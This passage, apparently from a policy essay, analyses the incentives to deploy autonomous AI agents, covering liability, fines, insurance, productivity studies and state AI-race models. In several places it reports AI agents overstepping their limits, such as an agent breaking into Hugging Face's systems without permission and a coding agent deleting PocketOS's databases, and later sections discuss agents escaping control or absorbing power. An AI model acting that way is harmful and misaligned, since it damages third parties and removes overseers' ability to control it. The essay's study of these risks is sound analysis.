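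Delay also costs the deployer money. After the incidents, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release. The size of the loss depends on whether other laboratories pause too. If they all pause for the same two months, each loses two months of sales but none falls behind. If one pauses alone, it also loses customers to the others. Part of the apparent loss from the accident then comes from falling behind, and a laboratory can avoid that part by fixing the problem without pausing.

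Customers may also leave, but only if they know that something went wrong. According to SGGP, California alleges that OpenAI admitted over 80 losses of control to investigators and made 27 of them public. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Australia's parliament that notifying victims was at their discretion. Both said they would welcome a law that required it.

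Customers also need a safer competitor to switch to. In its public reply to California, OpenAI said that every major laboratory had identified the same problem. If customers believe this, an accident at one laboratory makes them warier of agents in general and doesn't send them to a competitor. The laboratory that caused the accident then bears only part of the loss, and other sellers bear the rest.

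### What the courts can add

Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI, but a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology did. In late September, it asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. The group had not been hacked. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that the group claims it was harmed because it had to divert staff to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

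California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that the company's testing is a public nuisance and that its assurances about safety deceived the public. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026).

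The size of that threat depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts each of the 80 incidents, the total is $200,000, less than OpenAI spends in ten hours on its review of records. If it counts each misled user instead, a million such users would bring the total to $2.5 billion.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their incidents and safeguards. National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* expects the FTC to rely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of that section, but it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company later violates that order. The probe may therefore burden the laboratories more with future constraints than with fines.

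Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was partly to blame. If a hosting company's agents wiped a client's records, the company could not use their autonomy as a defense, but the client would usually still have to show that the company had been careless.

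Strict liability would spare the client that step, because it makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. National Law Review lists questions American courts would have to settle first, including whether an agent is a product or a service, what counts as a defect in a system built to act on its own, and whether victims can recover purely economic losses.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software and AI systems as products. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not fault. A court can presume the defect if the company fails to disclose evidence.

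But only natural persons can claim under the directive. Someone whose family photographs were destroyed by an agent sold in Europe could use it to sue the agent's maker, but a shop that lost its order book could not, and neither could an organisation in Hugging Face's position. The directive doesn't cover lost money either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this gap with JPMorgan's terms for an AI agent it offers, which leave the agent's losses with the customer.

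National laws also differ. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that in late October Germany was well advanced in adopting the directive and Spain was at an early stage. Italy has gone further than the directive requires in one respect. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, people harmed by an AI system there have benefited since 30 September from a presumption that the system caused the harm, and they can sue the company's liability insurer directly. The European Commission withdrew a broader proposal on AI liability in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are now split over reviving it.

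### Fines

Regulators can fine a company even if no victim sues. Under the EU's AI Act, the largest fines are 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for practices that the act bans. Developers of general-purpose models that breach their duties face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover. Authorities began enforcing these rules on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help run power grids or screen job applicants, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

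For a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine of 3 per cent is 600 million euros. That is enough to matter, but the maximum depends on the company's sales, not on how much damage an agent could do. The fine also applies only to breaches of duty, so a developer that met every duty and still caused a disaster would owe nothing under the act.

Australia plans fines for companies that breach safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. Its government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by models they developed. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027.

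### How insurance changes the sums

Insurance can weaken deterrence or preserve it, depending on whether the premium reflects a company's use of agents. In the stag hunt described earlier, each hosting company's borne harm from its own agents is 5. If an insurer covers 4 of that and charges the same premium whether or not the company uses agents, the borne harm falls to 1 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the insurer instead charges companies that use agents 4 more, using them still leaves a company 5 worse off, 4 in added premium and 1 in uninsured harm, and the game remains a stag hunt.

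Insurers do not yet know how to set such a premium because they have few past claims to go on, and some have responded by withdrawing cover. In January the body that drafts standard American policies released its first exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Large insurers have sought permission to exclude every AI-related claim from policies that protect directors and professionals. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company sells insurers evidence about AI risk, so she has a financial interest in this gap in cover.

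Cyber insurance has moved the other way, and leading insurers now state that they cover security failures caused by AI. But payouts on AI claims can be small. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that might pay only $500,000 on such a claim. These policies are also written for attacks by intruders, so they may not cover a company whose own agent deletes records using access the company gave it, as happened at PocketOS. Cover therefore becomes less likely as a company lets its agents do more, which makes autonomy more expensive than tool-like AI for a company that knows what its policy covers.

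The victim of somebody else's agents is in a better position to claim on insurance than the company that ran them. The victim's cyber policy will often pay whether the intruder was a person or a program, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts. The operator's policy may not cover harm its agents do to others. If the victim's insurer pays and can't recover the money from the operator, the cost spreads to everyone who buys cyber insurance, including companies that have kept their engineers in charge.

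### When the harm is larger than the firm

A court cannot take more from a company than the company has. Suppose a firm is worth 50 billion dollars and its agents carry a 5 per cent risk of causing a disaster. The table shows the most the firm can expect to pay under a law that makes it liable for all the harm.

| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm | Expected payment by the firm |
|---|---|---|
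| 10 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.5 billion |
| 50 billion | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 200 billion | 10 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 1 trillion | 50 billion | 2.5 billion |

Once the harm passes $50 billion, the firm has nothing more to lose. It would have no financial reason to spend even $1 million on a safeguard that cut a $1 trillion disaster to a $100 billion one, since either would bankrupt it. A safeguard that halved the chance of the $1 trillion disaster would save the public $25 billion in expected harm but would save the firm only $1.25 billion. If it cost $2 billion, the firm would be better off without it.

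A firm's inability to pay for all the harm it causes can also change the game. Suppose two such firms each gain 4 billion by deploying alone, gain 1 billion if both deploy, and lose 5 billion if only the other deploys. Suppose also that the disaster would harm only outsiders. If each firm could pay for all the harm it caused, it would bear 50 billion in harm, and neither would deploy. If the harm each firm bears is capped at 2.5 billion, each does better by deploying whatever the other does, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. Stricter liability can't change that, because the firms already stand to lose everything they have.

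The cap is lower for companies that are worth less. A struggling laboratory worth 2 billion that runs the same risk can expect to pay at most 100 million. Liability is therefore a weaker deterrent for companies with less to lose, which may also be the most desperate to catch up.

### Gabriel Weil's proposal

The law professor Gabriel Weil tries to get round this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He observes that AI developers create risks for people who have not agreed to them, and mostly do not pay for doing so. He considers negligence law a poor remedy because liability depends on whether a developer took the precautions a reasonable developer would take, and nobody yet knows which precautions make advanced AI safe. He would apply strict liability, so that the developer, which knows its system best, would have to decide whether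 a safeguard is worth buying or whether the system is too dangerous to deploy.

Some disasters would be too large for anyone to pay for, so Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases. If an accident could easily have been much worse, a court would add a sum for the disaster that did not happen. Suppose the 50-billion-dollar firm runs a 0.5 per cent risk of a trillion-dollar harm. The expected harm is 5 billion dollars, but the firm can expect to pay only 0.25 billion. If its agents were also likely to cause about a hundred small accidents that victims could prove, courts could recover the missing 4.75 billion by adding 47.5 million to each award. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that more money is available than the firm itself has.

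If the risk rises to 5 per cent, the missing sum rises to 47.5 billion dollars, and collecting it would take nearly everything the firm is worth before any disaster happened. Insurance on that scale is also hard to imagine. Cover of 200 billion dollars against the same risk would need a premium of at least 10 billion. According to Reuters, the entire cyber insurance market was worth nearly 15 billion last year. A supporter of Weil's plan could reply that a company that can't find an insurer for its agents should not deploy them. That is coherent, but the insurance requirement would then work as a ban, and lawmakers would have to be willing to enforce it as one.

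The proposal also depends on small accidents happening before large ones. If an agent behaved well until it could do great damage, the courts would have nothing to penalise before then. Even after a small accident, someone has to bring a case, and Hugging Face chose not to despite a very clear grievance.

Heavy damages might also discourage laboratories from looking for accidents or admitting to them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing its own records. If each such discovery could cost tens of millions, a laboratory would have a reason to keep fewer records. To counter this, Australia's planned law would give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, though this also reduces how much of the harm they bear.

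Another objection is that full liability can deter too much. A hosting company whose agents fix faults within seconds can't charge its customers for the whole benefit, so if it must pay for all the harm, it may keep its engineers in charge even when agents would leave the public better off. This objection is reasonable for everyday agents with modest risks, but it is much weaker when the possible harm is a trillion dollars, because the benefits the company fails to collect would have to be enormous to outweigh that harm.

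Liability law is also national, while the AI market is international. If American courts adopted Weil's rules and Chinese courts did not, American laboratories would bear more of the harm they cause than their Chinese rivals would, and might be the only ones to show restraint. Europe's directive partly avoids this problem by making importers liable for foreign products, but it can't cover a system that a foreign company or government runs for its own use.

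### If the agents escape control altogether

In the incidents of 2026, people could still shut the agents down. In a more serious loss of control, agents would pursue goals their operators did not want, and nobody could stop them. The operator's own systems, staff and owners would be in as much danger as everyone else, and the harm would reach them even if no court held the operator liable.

This changes little for the company's finances. If a firm worth 50 billion runs a 5 per cent risk that its agents destroy it, the expected loss is 2.5 billion. It would expect to pay the same if it ran that risk of being liable for a trillion-dollar accident, because it can't lose more than it is worth. But the people in charge would survive a bankruptcy and might not survive a loss of control, so fear for their own lives and families can hold them back when the company's finances would not.

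How strongly the risk of a disaster that would also harm deployers motivates them to show restraint depends on how likely they think it is. An executive who puts the chance at one in ten has a powerful personal reason for restraint, while one who dismisses it as science fiction considers only ordinary failures, which mostly harm others. These two executives could face the same revenues and laws, yet one would be in a stag hunt and the other in a prisoner's dilemma.

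### Do leaders bear what their companies and countries bear?

Companies and states act through people, who may not share in the consequences. If a laboratory goes bankrupt after an accident, its executives lose their shares but keep the salaries they have already earned. Insurance usually covers directors against claims of mismanagement. Insurers are trying to exclude AI from those policies, which would leave directors personally with more of the risk, as would criminal penalties for individuals. Executives can also send someone else to face public criticism. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear before the inquiry and that Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise.

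For heads of government the gap can be wider. The economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli found in *Political Bias and War* (2007) that leaders who receive a larger share of a war's gains than of its costs may fight when their countries would be better off at peace. The same reasoning applies to autonomous agents. Suppose that putting agents into the armed forces would bring a country benefits of 10 and expected harm of 15. A leader who enjoyed 2 per cent of the benefits, as prestige and votes, and suffered 1 per cent of the harm would gain 0.2 and lose 0.15, and so would deploy the agents even though the country as a whole should not.

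Elections can close some of this gap. In a survey taken in August, before the Medicare breach became public, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, so an Australian government that was careless with agents could expect to lose votes. But voters can punish only the failures they hear about, and armed forces and intelligence agencies can keep theirs secret more easily than a public insurer can. The harm may also come late, so that a leader who deploys agents and retires before they fail gets the benefits and leaves most of the harm to a successor.

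## What does a deployer gain by moving first, and lose by holding back alone?

A hosting company that expects its agents' mistakes to cost it 5 million dollars a year will still deploy them if it expects to gain 6 million. It gains G, the lone gain, if its rival holds back, or J + L, the joint gain plus the left-behind loss it avoids, if its rival deploys. A single figure for the value of agents therefore isn't enough to predict whether a company will deploy them.

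Suppose agents save companies A and B 1 million each on engineers, after the cost of the AI. If only A deploys them, it also repairs faults faster and wins customers worth another 3 million from B, so its lone gain is 4 million. B may lose more than A wins, because it keeps paying for the servers it rented for those customers. If B loses 5 million and the joint gain is only the 1 million saving, we get the numbers that produced the stag hunt earlier. A study of A's productivity would measure the saving but not the value of the customers.

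In the example that produced chicken, agents save each company 4 million, and the customers who move are worth 2 million to either company. Going first is therefore worth 6 million. If both deploy, they compete on price and each passes 3 million of its saving on to customers, so J is 1 million and following a rival is worth only 3 million.

The saving adds equally to the value of going first and of following, so it affects how much harm a company will tolerate but not whether a stag hunt or chicken can arise. Following is worth more than going first only if the customers who switch are worth more to the company that loses them than to the one that wins them, and the difference exceeds the price cuts. Field studies of agents mostly measure something close to the saving.

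### The case that agents outperform tools

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very advanced AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it, whereas an agent would also do the driving.

The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would push users from tools to agents. Many of the essay's examples predate modern language models, but its economic argument still explains most clearly why G might be large. The argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up most of the time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the firm decide more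 than twice as fast.

Suppose an AI at a hosting company takes half an hour to draft a repair, and an engineer takes another half hour to check it. Dropping the check would halve the time. If a better model then drafts ten times faster, the repair takes 33 minutes with the check and 3 without, so dropping the check makes the repair eleven times as fast. As AI improves, a company that keeps the check therefore gives up a larger speedup, even if the engineer works as fast as before. The argument is weaker where approval takes up little of the total time. A drug company that waits years for clinical trials loses almost nothing by having a chemist spend a day reviewing the AI's list of candidates.

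Gwern also mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system ran up losses before people could work out what was wrong. Taking people out of the process made such firms fast, but it also left nobody able to stop a mistake quickly. The approvals that are most profitable to drop may be the ones that would have caught the most expensive errors, so a company can't treat G and the harm it bears, h, as independent.

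Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. For instance, a clinical trial that adapts to early results can often stop sooner than one with a fixed number of patients. Gwern adds that an agent can always turn itself into a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool.

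Much of this argument does not bear on whether to deploy agents or keep a person in charge. A model that decides which part of a document to focus on, or how long to compute, is still a tool if a person approves whatever it does to the outside world. The claim that agents can't do worse also holds only if, as Gwern acknowledges, the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's databases had not learned this.

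### The case that tools are enough

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. They argue that it could propose good experiments by calculating which results would be most informative. If so, choosing what to learn next does not require an agent, which weakens part of Gwern's second argument. A person would still have to run or authorise each experiment, so the speed argument still holds.

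Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for agents, estimating the probability that a proposed action would do harm and blocking it if the risk was too high. This would reduce h while keeping most of G. It would improve safety but could make restraint less likely, since a company that holds back only because of the harm would have less reason to.

Bengio and colleagues claim that non-agentic systems could deliver many of AI's benefits. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) makes a similar case for building powerful tools instead of autonomous general AI. He goes further, and the stated prospect in his website's summary of the chapter *Engineering the future* is "all of the benefits without the risks". That claim is hard to reconcile with Amdahl's law, because some benefits consist of speed that no human reviewer can match. The claim by Bengio and colleagues is plausible, especially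 for science and medicine, but their Scientist AI is a research plan, so nobody has compared its performance with an agent's.

Even if tools could give society 90 per cent of the value of agents, a company might be unable to hold back. If customers can see which host repairs faults faster, a small difference in speed could lead a large share of them to switch. The performance gap between tools and agents determines how much society benefits, while G and L depend on how strongly customers react to that gap.

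### What coding agents have added to output

Programming offers the best measurements because programmers' software records every change to their code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) come closest to comparing tools and agents directly in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They distinguish three kinds of AI. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A supervised agent edits files while the developer watches and approves its changes. An unsupervised agent works on a task alone, then submits a pull request, a set of changes for somebody to review.

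The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had not adopted the tool but had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They compared how much each person's output had changed from its earlier average. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as percentages of the developer's previous output.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unsupervised agents |
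|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 10 | 20 | not measured |

Adding up each row gives the paper's totals of roughly 180 per cent more commits and 30 per cent more releases. But the 30 per cent figure leaves out unsupervised agents, because they can't publish releases themselves and the researchers couldn't isolate their contribution to releases people published. The 30 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that the most autonomous tools have little effect on finished software.

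Even these unsupervised agents are less autonomous than the systems at issue here, because a person still reviews the pull request before the changes enter the main code. The comparison therefore shows how much a company can gain while a person still approves the changes, but it is only indirect evidence of how much more the company might gain by dropping that approval.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop from code to releases to human work at the later stages, such as review and testing. They fitted a model of software production to the autocomplete results and found that extra code is a poor substitute for that work. In the fitted model, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10 per cent if the amount of human work at each later stage stayed the same. This explains why companies that keep people in charge gain modestly. It also suggests, in line with Gwern's argument,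 that a company could pull well ahead by dropping human review, provided the unreviewed code worked.

Some of the measured effect may not come from AI. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool that does not use AI, also made 23 per cent more commits in the long run, perhaps partly because people pick up new tools when they are about to be busy. The results come from public projects, which may differ from commercial ones. But the effect of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose sharply among early adopters after a stronger model arrived in November 2025, so figures for 2025 may understate what current agents can do.

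### A company that drifted away from review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when human checks become the bottleneck. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

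Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month before the order and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this rise was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed to remove trends that affected everyone. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

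As the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, the share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. By the end, people left written comments on only about a fifth of all pull requests and approved about half without comment. The firm's target concerned only output, but the firm had also moved a long way towards autonomy.

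The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and AI-written changes did not lead to more bug fixes than expected. This is some evidence that a firm can relax review of ordinary code without an immediate drop in quality. But these measures would miss an undiscovered security hole or a rare accident like the one at PocketOS.

Removing people may not always save time. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compared open-source pull requests by people alone, by AI alone and by people working with AI, and found that those by people working with AI closed fastest. However, the tasks may have differed between the groups, and most of the joint pull requests closed without an explicit review, so the result does not show that careful human checking is quick.

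The company study's main limitation for the games is that it includes no competitors. The researchers did not measure whether the firm won customers, and more than 70 per cent of developers now report using AI every day, so many of its rivals probably became more productive too. To the extent that they did, the extra output counts toward J. Measuring G would require a market in which one firm used agents and a comparable rival did not.

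### Rising use, flat earnings

If adopting agents gave companies a large and lasting advantage, it should eventually appear in their profits. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for the McKinsey report *The state of AI in 2026*. Among respondents at companies with more than 1 billion dollars in revenue, 40 per cent said their company was scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 per cent. Yet the share of all respondents who said AI had added anything to their company's operating earnings stayed at 37 per cent.

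The earnings question covered all uses of AI, not just agents, and respondents gave their own estimates. It asked whether AI had contributed to earnings, so the 37 per cent would stay the same if earnings grew at companies that had already said yes.

A flat result also fits two different markets. In one, agents are worth little, so a company that held back would lose little. In the other, agents save a lot of money, but all the competitors have them and pass the savings on to customers. Profits barely change in that market either, yet a company that gave up its agents would lose customers quickly. J is small in both markets, while L is small in the first and large in the second.

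App store data are ambiguous in the same way. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79 to 86 per cent. This is evidence against agents having brought app makers as a group a large gain, but a developer who used agents before everyone else might still have done well.

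The survey does contain one sign of customers moving. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build its own with coding agents. Software sellers lost those sales to their own customers, and could have lost them even if they had deployed agents in their own businesses, so the loss is not strictly L.

### Selling autonomy and using it

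The developer of an agent makes money when customers use it, whether or not those customers profit. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per programmer, while pull requests per programmer rose only 1.7-fold. Anthropic's revenue from each programmer therefore grew far faster than the programmer's output. In the McKinsey survey, about a fifth of respondents said that operating costs had limited their use of AI.

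At 856 dollars per engineer per month, a hosting company with 50 engineers would pay about 514,000 dollars a year for agents. It profits only if the agents save or earn more than that. If two such companies both deploy agents and compete away the savings, neither ends up better off, while the developer that supplies the agents collects more than a million dollars a year. The companies could then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and the developer would have a strong incentive to tell each of them that the other is about to deploy.

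Developers also compete with one another. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It online companion to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, attributes the laboratories' work on agents to business sense and users' demand. If that is right, a laboratory that sold only tools would risk losing customers to one that sold agents. Customers can switch quickly. The company in the study by He and colleagues began using Claude Code around July 2025 and had retired Cursor, its previous coding tool, by February 2026. Cursor offers agents too, so the switch does not show that customers leave because a product lacks autonomy.

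We therefore can't infer a developer's gains from a deployer's. A laboratory could have a large G and L while its customers gain little. It might face a prisoner's dilemma even though two of those customers would happily keep their engineers in charge.

### What a state could gain

States weigh security as well as money. Gwern applies Amdahl's law to American drone warfare, arguing that the Air Force struggled to recruit enough pilots to oversee its drones and that pressure to keep up operations weakened human control. Gwern also reports that by 2019 Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards. This is evidence that military planners expected an advantage from autonomy, but it does not show how large the advantage would be against an opponent that kept its own pilots in charge.

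The loss from holding back alone (L) may also be much larger than the gain from moving first (G). A government with no wish to conquer anybody may gain little from being the only one with autonomous weapons, but could lose a war if it were the only one without them. Its estimates of both G and L would rest on judgements about wars that have not happened.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million code changes by 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, a "modest and shrinking lead" over other countries. If the gap keeps narrowing, other countries will come to share much of what the United States now gains alone. But the study measured how much code AI wrote, not the deployment of agents or the effect on national income.

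Much larger estimates of G depend on the idea that a lead in AI could be decisive. If a state's agents could improve AI faster than its rivals' researchers, a lead of a few months might grow until the rivals could not resist that state militarily or economically. Being first, or preventing a rival from being first, would then be worth almost anything.

Aguirre disputes this in *Control Inversion*, an essay that the Keep The Future Human website promotes, arguing that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". On that view, the winning state would suffer great harm and never gain the power it had hoped to use, because the agents would hold it. The disagreement is about whether people could control such agents, and data on today's coding tools can't resolve it. A government's estimate of G therefore depends largely on its view of a technology that does not yet exist.

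### How well each quantity is known

Researchers know more about the joint gain than about the other two. They have measured how much AI agents and assistants add to programmers' output at a time when most programmers use AI, and found large increases in code and smaller ones in finished software. It is still uncertain how much the extra output raises profits, and there is less evidence from other trades.

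The gain from being the only company to deploy autonomous AI is partly known, because it includes the saving the company would make even if its rivals deployed too. The part that comes from winning a rival's customers is mostly guesswork, because a company can rarely find a comparable rival that still uses AI only as a tool.

For companies, the loss from holding back alone is the payoff closest to conjecture. None of these studies tracks a business that held back from agents while its competitors deployed them, or counts any customers it lost. The data could exist, since 78 per cent of McKinsey's respondents at smaller companies did not report scaling up agents, and some of those companies must be competing with firms that are doing so. For states, both the gain from deploying alone and the loss from holding back alone are conjecture, because they depend on a war or a loss of control that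 nobody has observed.

Even someone who is sure that agents raise productivity by half would need better figures for G and L to tell whether rising harm would produce a stag hunt or chicken.

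## Is the contest between states a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

The common view, which Cobben and colleagues share, is that races for capability are prisoner's dilemmas. Most of the papers here find that this holds only under some beliefs about risk. Governments can't measure what they would gain by leading in AI or lose by falling behind, but they can work out what they would have to believe for restraint to make sense. Several papers try to do this for rivals such as the United States and China.

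None of these papers is about the choice between tools and agents. The states in them choose whether to race towards AGI or superintelligence, or to slow down or pause. Only one state can win the prize, which arrives once, and the harm is a catastrophe that strikes both. The payoffs from using agents are different. A ministry that lets agents handle its paperwork gains a little every year, and an agent that loses tax records mostly hurts the country that deployed it.

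The models apply most directly where autonomy speeds up AI research itself. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss the possibility that AI systems will build better successors in ever shorter cycles. They suggest that the work coding agents already do for AI engineers may be an early stage of this. A government that let agents run its AI research without approving each step would in effect be choosing to race. The models may also fit autonomous weapons, to the extent that a failure could start a war that neither side wanted, but they have little relevance to agents that process tax returns.

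### RAND's test

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race using four quantities. Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets A, and the other gets B, its gain from adopting its rival's AGI.

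If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. With the baseline pace as restraint and acceleration as defection, the payoffs are:

- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c
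- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

A country gains by accelerating alone (T > R) if (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. This product is the increase in the country's chance of being first, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. If it is smaller than c, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which here is a stag hunt.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, and being first is worth 80 more than being second, so the improvement is worth 16.

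| c | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25 | 60 | 51 | 19 | 35 | Stag hunt |

A country gains 6 by breaking a mutual pause if c is 10, but loses 9 if c is 25. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore only one of the report's two results, despite its title. Abraham and colleagues don't assign numbers to the four quantities, so the model can't show which result applies to Washington and Beijing.

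In the stag hunt, each country still has to decide whether it trusts the other. It loses 9 by breaking a mutual pause and 16 by pausing alone, so it should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 64 per cent likely to pause too. This trust threshold is 16 divided by the sum of the two losses, 16 + 9.

With these payoffs, the threshold is (0.5 − x)(A − B) divided by c, or 16 divided by c. It falls to one half when c is 32 and to one tenth when c is 160, but it never reaches zero. However large c is, a country that is sure its rival will accelerate gains 16 by accelerating too. This is the case described earlier, where the first deployment does all the damage. Abraham and colleagues conclude that, besides a shared fear of catastrophe, the two countries need ways to verify each other's restraint.

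That conclusion assumes that both countries lose c even if the cautious country develops AGI first. The assumption makes sense for the risk that the race leads to war. It makes less sense for the risk of losing control of a hastily built system, because the cautious country might finish first with a safer one. If both countries instead lose c only when a country that accelerated finishes first, and the other numbers stay the same, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until c reaches about 23. Once c passes about 53, restraint is best even against a rival that accelerates, because the cautious country has a 30 per cent chance of preventing the disaster by finishing first.

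### How likely does catastrophe have to be?

The expected harm c combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. People who argue about AI usually disagree about each of these independently, so it helps to separate them.

Suppose a mutual pause leaves both states as they are, with a payoff of 0. A state that builds superintelligence alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it loses control, which happens with probability p. The expected payoff from building alone is (1 − p)W − pD. When p exceeds W / (W + D), this payoff is negative and the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt.

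The crossover comes at a 10 per cent risk of extinction if extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. If the two are equal, a state would break the pause unless it thought extinction was more likely than not. Somebody who puts the risk at 5 per cent would therefore see a prisoner's dilemma if they thought extinction nine times as bad, and a stag hunt if they thought it 99 times as bad.

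The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because a state that broke a mutual pause would be ahead of its rival. But the harm from losing does affect how confident a state must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too. Suppose W is 1, D is 9 and p is 20 per cent, and each state has an even chance of winning if both build. If the harm from losing to the rival is 1, a state should pause once it is 44 per cent confident that its rival will. If losing is as bad as doom, with a harm of 9, the state needs to be 80 per cent confident.

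Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought that way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. This attitude doesn't by itself create a prisoner's dilemma. Officials who dread defeat but see little value in victory would still prefer a mutual pause and have no wish to break it, but they would abandon it on fairly weak evidence that the other side was cheating.

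### The argument from the racers' own assumptions

*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that the contest is a stag hunt without estimating the probability of losing control. It starts from two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival.

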